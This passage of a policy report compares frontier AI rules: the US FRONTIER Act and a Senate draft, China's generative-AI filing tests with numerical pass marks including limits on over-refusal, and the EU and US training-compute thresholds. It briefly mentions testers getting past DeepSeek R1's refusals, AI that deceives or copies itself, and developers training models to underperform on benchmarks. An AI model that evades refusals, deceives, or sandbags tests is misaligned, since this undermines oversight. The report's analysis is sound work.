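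The verifier has more to lose, because it forfeits its licence if models it has verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. It is exempt only if it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and can show that the developer failed to make it, so it has a strong reason to report any weakness it suspects. However, the developer chooses and pays the verifier, which may encourage leniency even though the bill requires independence from the industry. Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the verifier, since they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

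The smaller of the developers that the bill counts as large would undergo an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much like the Illinois audit. The bill separates this audit from the verifiers' assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

The bill's most forceful outcome standard is a power to issue emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (one that is present or impending). A verifier that reached this conclusion would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing,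 at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million per day.

This power resembles the bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, but it binds a developer only after an official makes a finding about a specific model. The government must also prove that the model is dangerous. A working attack, or a test showing that the model has a dangerous ability, can help prove this. The power would be of little use against a model that nobody had tested well, or one whose danger was serious but not imminent.

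The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state ban on releasing dangerous models doesn't clearly fall under any of those three kinds of duty, so a court might have to decide whether a state could still enact one.

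### The Senate draft

In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would combine a duty of care with a power to block models. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) identified the negotiators as Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

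The duty of care would bring back half of SB 1047. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Commerce Secretary request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. A developer could submit plans, test records and descriptions of its safeguards, much as it does under a process rule.

The power to block a release would be an outcome standard applied in advance. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The senators had published no text, had not settled how much power the government would have, and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The effect of the power to block would depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If the government had to show that a model is dangerous, it could use the evidence that evaluations are best at producing, whereas a company that had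 to show its model is safe would face the same problem as a developer claiming the exemption in the early drafts of SB 1047.

### Where the federal proposals stand

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act. He also wanted to add language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That language could be a process rule, such as a duty to maintain and test barriers, or an outcome standard, such as a ban on letting a model reach outside systems. None of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*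 (Saxena, 2026). The Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

| Federal measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it restore an outcome standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Signed; company participation is voluntary | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July | Partly; it defined acceptable mitigation |
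| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House; not enacted | Yes, through emergency orders and, less directly, the standard for verifiers |
| Senate draft | Talks stalled in September; not enacted | Yes, if it keeps the power to block releases |

After-the-fact liability is also under discussion again. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat floated a draft in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The draft is closer to what Anthropic requested in 2024 than anything in the three state laws.

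Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, which Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it and could change its clauses on verification and emergency orders.

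## What do China's filing rules test before a service may launch?

China's pre-launch tests for generative AI focus on what a service says. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must check the chatbot's answers for 31 kinds of unacceptable content, and officials then run their own tests. A technical standard sets numerical pass marks for these checks, so this part of the system comes close to an outcome standard applied before launch. Chinese documents also discuss weapons and loss of human control over AI, but mostly as guidance without pass marks.

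China has two procedures called *bei'an*, usually translated as "filing". Algorithm filing is largely paperwork, but filing a generative AI service includes tests that the service can fail.

### Filing an algorithm

Algorithm filing began with the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, which took effect on 1 March 2022 (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The rules cover software that selects, ranks or generates information for users, from video feeds to search results. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", broad terms for the power to influence what people think or to bring them together to act. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, coordinates the system with the authorities for telecommunications, public security and market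 regulation.

A provider can launch its service before filing, but must file within ten working days of the launch. The Guangzhou government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains that the company registers online and submits the algorithm once officials have approved the company's details. It hands in a letter of commitment, an account of how it meets its security responsibilities, a self-assessment report, and the algorithm description it will publish. If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to grant the filing and issue a number, which the provider must display on its website or app.

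The filing duty is a process rule. The authorities can refuse a filing if a document is missing, but acceptance does not depend on the algorithm achieving any particular result. They can separately inspect an algorithm's security and order corrections. A provider that fails to file and then refuses to correct this can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000). In January 2023, regulations on synthetic media extended the filing duty to companies that supply the underlying technology, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's guide to China's AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

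### Filing a generative AI service

The second procedure rests on rules that took effect in August 2023, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services with the same public-opinion properties to carry out a security assessment and complete algorithm filing. Officials have built a much more demanding process on this short article. The Guangzhou government describes six steps:

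1. The company contacts the provincial internet regulator and obtains the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, which include a safety assessment report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the service in-house and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial regulator.
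5. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and runs safety tests. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
6. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

The company must provide two test accounts, one with its additional content filters on and one with them off, so officials can see both what a customer would see and what the model produces by itself.

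The filing procedure works much like a licence, although its name suggests a simple notification. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, describes it as a laborious process that a model must complete to be legal for use in China. Regulators warn providers that break the Measures and order them to correct the problem, and can suspend the service of those that refuse. But the Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without filing it.

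An app that calls an already filed model through a programming interface needs only registration, a lighter procedure that local regulators handle. The company does not submit a safety assessment report. This saves officials from testing the same model again, though an app's own instructions and data can make it behave differently from the underlying model.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

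### The pass marks

The detailed tests come from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It released a first version, TC260-003, in February 2024, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A company could assess itself or hire a third party. If it assessed itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report.

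A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main numbers. State institutes and universities helped draft it, as did Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, whose own services must meet it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation.

Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern the rights of other people, including privacy and reputation. The last two are seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content, and they apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

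| What the assessor checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |
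| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% contain none of the risks |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% contain none of the risks |

In the national standard, the last two checks apply separately to text, images, audio and video. The company must also sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

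These numbers do not all have the same legal weight. The T in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself, although regulators use it to support filing. The 90% mark and the 5% limit on data sources are among the standard's requirements, while the refusal marks, sample sizes and question banks are in an appendix headed "for reference". Regulators still seem to apply a limit on refusals in practice. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes press reporting that attributes this claim to people who help companies through the tests.

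A chatbot that refused every question could score 100% on the first test, because a refusal normally contains none of the 31 risks. But it would exceed the limit on refusals, which applies to questions a chatbot should answer. These must cover Chinese politics, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health.

### A service that fails by one answer

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. It refuses too many ordinary questions, so the company makes it less cautious and tests it again.

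| Test | Needed to pass | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | 900 of 1,000 | 921 | 912 |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | 900 of 1,000 | 934 | 925 |
| Refusals where it should refuse | 285 of 300 | 291 | 284 |
| Refusals where it should answer | At most 15 of 300 | 21 | 12 |
| Result | | Fails | Fails |

The first version wrongly refuses 7% of the questions it should answer. The second fixes this problem but misses the other refusal mark by one answer. Under the national standard's appendix, one missed mark makes the model's output "non-compliant". Under the 2024 document, a company that failed some provisions could still report that it "partially met" the requirements if it explained the failure and how it planned to correct it.

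A difference of one answer is well within the sampling error. The 95% margin around a 95% refusal rate on 300 questions is about 2.5 percentage points, or seven answers. For the main test, the standard error of a 90% score on 1,000 questions is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.9 points, so a service that scores exactly 90% may have a true rate anywhere from about 88% to 92%. The true rate here means its average over all the questions from which the sample was drawn.

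| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of scoring at least 900 of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

Repeated attempts make a weak service more likely to pass. If each attempt uses an independent sample from a large question bank, a model with a true rate of acceptable answers of 89% has about a 43% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if the company changes nothing. To be 95% confident that the true rate was above 90%, a regulator would have to require about 916 acceptable answers instead of 900.

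Sampling error is still a fairly small problem for this test, and the regulator could reduce it by asking more questions. If the bank contains only 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 covers half of them and the margin of error shrinks to 1.3 points. But this margin applies only to the model's score on that bank, not to its performance on questions the bank omits.

### Why the state can put a number on speech

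The 90% mark for acceptable answers is an outcome standard because a company may reach it by filtering training data, retraining the model or using some other method. The standard defines the tested content as the model's direct output before any further processing, so a company cannot reach the mark by adding a filter to that output.

China can set such a mark because an assessor can tell from the text of an answer whether it promotes separatism, for example, without predicting what the reader will do next. The state has also already decided that this content is unacceptable, so the assessor does not have to make the kind of value judgement that makes a limit on catastrophic risk so hard to set. China is therefore a partial exception to the pattern of process rules, but it fits the hypothesis because it sets numerical standards where a sample of answers can show whether the model complies.

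The standard sets no pass mark for general accuracy, even though assessors could also estimate how often a chatbot gets facts wrong. It requires only that companies use "technical measures" to reduce errors. Political priorities seem to have decided which measurable results received a numerical limit. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) interprets the standards as reflecting the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party objects to.

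The percentage also depends partly on subjective judgement. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether an answer harms the national image. Each company writes its own procedures for identifying each risk, so a strict company and a lenient one could score the same answers differently.

Most of the standard consists of other kinds of rule. Companies must train the people who label data, keep records of where data came from and reassess a model after an important update. The appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly. Under a prescriptive rule about menus, a user should need no more than four clicks to stop a company from training on what they type.

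### From the question bank to everyday use

A service can pass while doing badly on the subjects that matter most to the regulator. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14, a total of 1,130. In a bank of 2,000, the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. Only 400 questions have to concern socialist core values, so a model that gave unacceptable answers to half of those and acceptable answers to everything else would score 90%. The refusal test would catch some of these failures, but mainly on blatant questions.

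Companies can also prepare for the tests. The Wall Street Journal found agencies that coach companies to pass, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a brief summary of the newspaper's report. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. This is sensible, but the standard's requirements for models do not oblige companies to keep those questions out of the final test. Monthly updates to the bank make memorised answers less useful, and the officials' own tests are a stronger safeguard if companies cannot predict the questions.

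Two studies show how Chinese systems behave outside the filing tests. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined five public chatbots in March 2025: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. With help from experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 sensitive questions. They asked each question five times on each service in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They also intercepted the traffic between the chatbot and the user's computer, which revealed text the services had tried to hide.

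Filters that block a question before the model answers were very consistent, but filters that block the answer were much less so. Some services displayed part or all of an answer before replacing it with an error message, and nearly complete answers sometimes reached the user's computer even though the screen no longer showed them. These filters operate outside the model, so a test of the model's direct output would not measure how well they work. Asking each question once would also miss failures that appear only on some attempts. Because the 80 questions were chosen to trigger censorship, the results do not establish whether a service would have met the 90% mark.

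Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that differences in general ability do not fully explain it. They caution that the study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

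DeepSeek's figure is the most relevant to the pass marks, because the other three Chinese models date from 2023, before TC260-003 existed. The 5% limit applies only to a bank of questions that the company thinks a model should answer, so a refusal rate of 36% does not mean that DeepSeek broke it. The rate does show that users can learn little from a score on that bank about how a model will handle the political questions they might ask. Some answers were also false, including one from a Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. An assessor looking for subversive content might well pass that answer. If the test is supposed to measure whether a chatbot is reliable, that is a clear case of low construct validity.

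The CAC supplements the filing test with audits by specialised teams, according to Pan and Xu, who also describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which companies strengthened their filters for political and pornographic content. CSET nevertheless doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

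### Weapons and loss of control

In the 2024 document, Chinese standard-setters also told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. They included no test for these risks. The 2025 national standard dropped the chapter containing this warning, and none of its 31 risks explicitly covers biological or chemical weapons or loss of control. A tester could count instructions for a nerve agent as "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require any questions about them.

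TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, released in September 2025, goes much further. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that it significantly develops the first version's coverage of risks, including the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that it sets out a scheme for grading how serious a risk is. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. These are only recommendations, and the framework does not make a filing depend on a model's grade.

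The existing pass marks would work poorly for these risks. A 90% mark on questions about pathogens would allow 100 dangerous answers in every 1,000. Even if the mark were 100%, a model that passed all 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, and assessors would need expert knowledge to tell whether an answer gave real help. A high refusal rate on plainly worded questions would also be weak evidence that a model can resist attackers. CAISI's testers got past the refusals of DeepSeek's R1-0528 almost every time, although the filters on a public chatbot might have stopped some of those answers.

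A refusal test for weapons could still be useful as a minimum. It would catch a model that told anyone who asked how to make a nerve agent. The regulator already has the test accounts and staff to run it, and would mainly need suitable questions and people qualified to judge the answers.

### What changed in 2026

China extended its rules to more kinds of product in 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January. The January issue of 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's bulletin on AI, describes it as a foundation for governing AI. In April the CAC and four other departments issued rules for services that imitate human personality and interaction. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), these rules require providers to manage security from deployment to the end of the service, and restrict them from sharing records of users'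 conversations with others. The rules took effect in July.

The CAC also began listing services that run on a phone instead of a remote server. Its July notice listed seven that had completed filing, and three more followed in September and October. The national standard requires these services to have a keyword filter on the device and to update it when the phone is online, because the provider cannot monitor every conversation from its own servers.

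Beijing reported in February that it had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The first stage of a new CAC campaign against the misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, as 植德律师事务所 reported in July. These totals cover AI products in general, so they cannot be used to work out how many filed services broke the rules after passing.

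None of these changes sets a pass mark for help with weapons or for loss of control. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster work on a general AI law, which could make parts of Framework 2.0 binding. A duty to grade a model's risks would still be a process rule, unless the law also named a grade at which the company had to withhold the model.

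## Why do laws use training compute to decide who is covered?

China's filing rules apply to services that can influence public opinion, while the EU and the US states identify frontier models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold determines who must follow a rule, but not how safe a model must be. Developers may sell models far above the threshold, and being below it doesn't mean a model has passed a safety test. A developer that exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes on more duties, whereas a carmaker that exceeds the EU's limit on nitrogen oxides breaks the law.

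### Estimating training compute

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it has learned in numerical parameters. For each token in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model forwards and about four more to work backwards and correct the parameters. This gives the usual estimate of training compute, *C*, for a model with *P* parameters and *D* training tokens:

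*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the US states' threshold of 10²⁶.

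Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formula needs the number of active parameters. A model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens comes to

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

which is below both lines. These are the published figures for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 with 671 billion parameters in all. Anyone who used the total by mistake would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and place the model on the wrong side of the EU's line.

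A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 84 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Regulators still have to decide which operations count toward the threshold. The Commission includes those used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discards. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments whose only contribution was what staff learned from them.

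### The thresholds and their origin

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they were developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their red-teaming results. This general threshold was meant for future models, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, found that no model had officially been reported to cross it by July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶.

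The order is no longer in force, but according to CSIS, most state bills still use its compute threshold as their reference point, and the EU's negotiators used that threshold as a benchmark while choosing one ten times lower.

| Law or order | Compute threshold | Further condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
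| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | The model generates language, or images or video from text | In force |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training compute cost at least $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10²⁶ | For most duties, the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force in California; from January 2027 in the other two |

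The EU's lower threshold, 10²³ floating-point operations, is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as much compute.

None of these numbers marks a known level of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no research identified 10²⁶ as the point where models become likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended that threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

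### Why legislators chose compute

According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use training compute mainly because it offers an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A developer has to reserve chips long before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. The Commission expects an estimate before the main run begins, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody can test the model's abilities before the run, because the model does not exist yet. An early trigger also lets a law require developers to protect the model from theft during training.

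Compute is also easy to check. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. They estimate that renting chips for the final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, so a threshold also exempts most small firms and university groups.

Developers have much less room to dispute a training compute figure, which is calculated by multiplication, than to dispute whether a biology test was realistic. A developer would also gain little by cutting compute to stay under the compute threshold, because with the same methods it would end up with a weaker model. It could more easily evade a threshold based on a particular benchmark, by training a model to do badly on that benchmark while keeping the underlying ability.

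Disputes are still possible near the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because it treats safeguards as part of the developer's duties once the law applies.

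The threshold therefore puts the burden of uncertain measurement on the developer. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and explains that it could not feasibly list the abilities that make a model general-purpose. In this case, at least, a regulator openly used a measure of inputs because it had no workable measure of abilities. The Commission may later add benchmarks to its definition of a general-purpose model.

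### How many models are above each line

Regulators can demand compute figures from developers, but outsiders usually have to estimate them. If a developer has published the size of its model and training data, or its chips and training time, Epoch AI calculates compute from those. Otherwise, it often infers compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this second method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have put the model above the EU's threshold.

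The most recent count, which CSIS took from Epoch's data in May 2026, has three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. It conflicts with a longer list that Epoch published earlier, whose newest entries date from mid-2025. That list has 33 models at or above 10²⁵, ten of which Epoch labels speculative, and another 22 that Epoch could not confidently place below 10²⁵. The list puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ and Claude Opus 4, speculatively, at 1.5 × 10²⁶.

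The disagreement over compute estimates affects which companies appear to be covered. CSIS reasons that the state criterion would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI, but Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 would add Anthropic. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models exceeded the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as of May 2025.

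The same report projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The count in May 2026 was three, well short of the projection. Developers may have done fewer very large training runs than expected, or they may have disclosed too little for anyone to estimate the compute they used. An outside count cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the projection for 2030 is even roughly right, regulators will have to raise the threshold or supervise far more models than they do now.

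### How compute and risk come apart

Heim and Koessler describe how compute relates to risk in three steps. More compute generally lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, and risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

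The link between compute and ability weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep pace, but the law would then cover more small firms, which can also afford more compute each year. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost less than $20 million by late 2028. Falling prices are a reason to raise the threshold to spare small firms, even though the models above it would be no safer.

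Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates a more immediate gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens of private training data. Generating them takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³ operations. A developer then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the new ones, which takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. The Commission's rules count both amounts, so the smaller model's total is 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the EU's threshold. The rules do not count the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations that trained the larger model, although the smaller model may have acquired much of the larger one's ability.

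New York's legislators tried to close this gap. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the final version does not mention distillation. CSIS thinks the legislators probably realised that the clause would have missed small, powerful models made by other techniques.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the approaches that score well, has also made it matter more which stages of training a law counts. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the initial run on a huge body of text, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute. Within months, OpenAI released o1, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning to reason before answering. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that training after the initial run took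 10% to 20% of the total, and many observers expected that share to grow. A model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training would exceed the EU's threshold if later training made up a fifth of its total compute, but not if only pre-training counted.

OpenAI's small reasoning models are probably the best evidence against relying on training compute. In early 2025, a few months after the full-size o1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, which matched it in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, though OpenAI has not published the figures.

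Models like these also give better results when a company spends more computing power on each answer, which adds nothing to their training compute. The company can also run hundreds of small models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why such a group should count as less dangerous than one large model merely because each model in it took less compute to train.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as a first filter, with capability tests deciding what safeguards a model needs. EU law uses a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users. Using compute this way answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models well, because the later tests can clear them, but it does less about dangerous models below the threshold, which the law may never require anyone to test. This gap matters less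 when the developer also makes larger models, as OpenAI does, because the law already covers the company. A firm that only distils other companies' models could escape the law altogether.

### The EU's power to designate models

As a partial remedy, the EU lets the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, and the Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the EU market. The developer's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

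To designate a model, the Commission needs to measure either how the model compares with the strongest models or how widely people use it. Both are easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe, because testers can compare models fairly reliably and a company can count its business customers.

But the power depends on officials noticing the right model and testing it in time. If a developer has already released a model for anyone to download, officials cannot recall the copies through designation. An early version of California's SB 53 had a slower procedure, which legislators dropped. The Attorney General would have reported risky smaller developers to the legislature, and those developers would not have been covered until a new law passed.

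### Capability triggers

A law could instead apply whenever a model shows a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network. This trigger is more closely tied to the risk than compute is, and it would cover small models with the ability as well as large ones. But it requires evaluations that measure the ability accurately enough for a low score to justify exempting the developer, and current evaluations rarely do.

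Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. They also note that such abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. They would still consider covering developers whose models clearly show highly dangerous abilities, if lawmakers drafted the trigger cautiously.

The incentive problem is smaller if every developer above a compute threshold has to run the tests, as Heim and Koessler propose. A developer then cannot avoid regulation by skipping the tests, though it can still run them half-heartedly. The rule would also still miss dangerous models trained with less compute than the threshold.

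Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in efficiency. If a new method doubles what developers can achieve with each operation, a model trained that way with 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ relative to the old method. This comparison depends on a measure of performance, so someone still has to choose a good test. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

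### Regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers as firms. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if internal processes fail, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does after shipping it.

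Many of the risks they describe don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to stop an employee from sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a capable model with a weaker one that holds dangerous biological data. A rule that covers firms rather than models can address all of these. Such a rule also doesn't need to define when an updated model counts as new, because the firm can report major new abilities at regular intervals, regardless of how it names its products.

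Accountants already know how to make the measurements this trigger requires, but they would need a definition of which spending counts and which companies to group together. A developer might split its research among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already combine related companies in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt to do this would be obvious. They are probably right about subsidiaries, but the definition of spending may cause more trouble. Their clause depends on the purpose of the research, and a large technology company could classify much of its work as something else.

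They also argue that compute thresholds raise too many technical questions, such as whether synthetic data and failed experiments count. The Commission answered both eleven days after their paper came out, so the questions are manageable. But the answers may need frequent revision, and states could give different ones.

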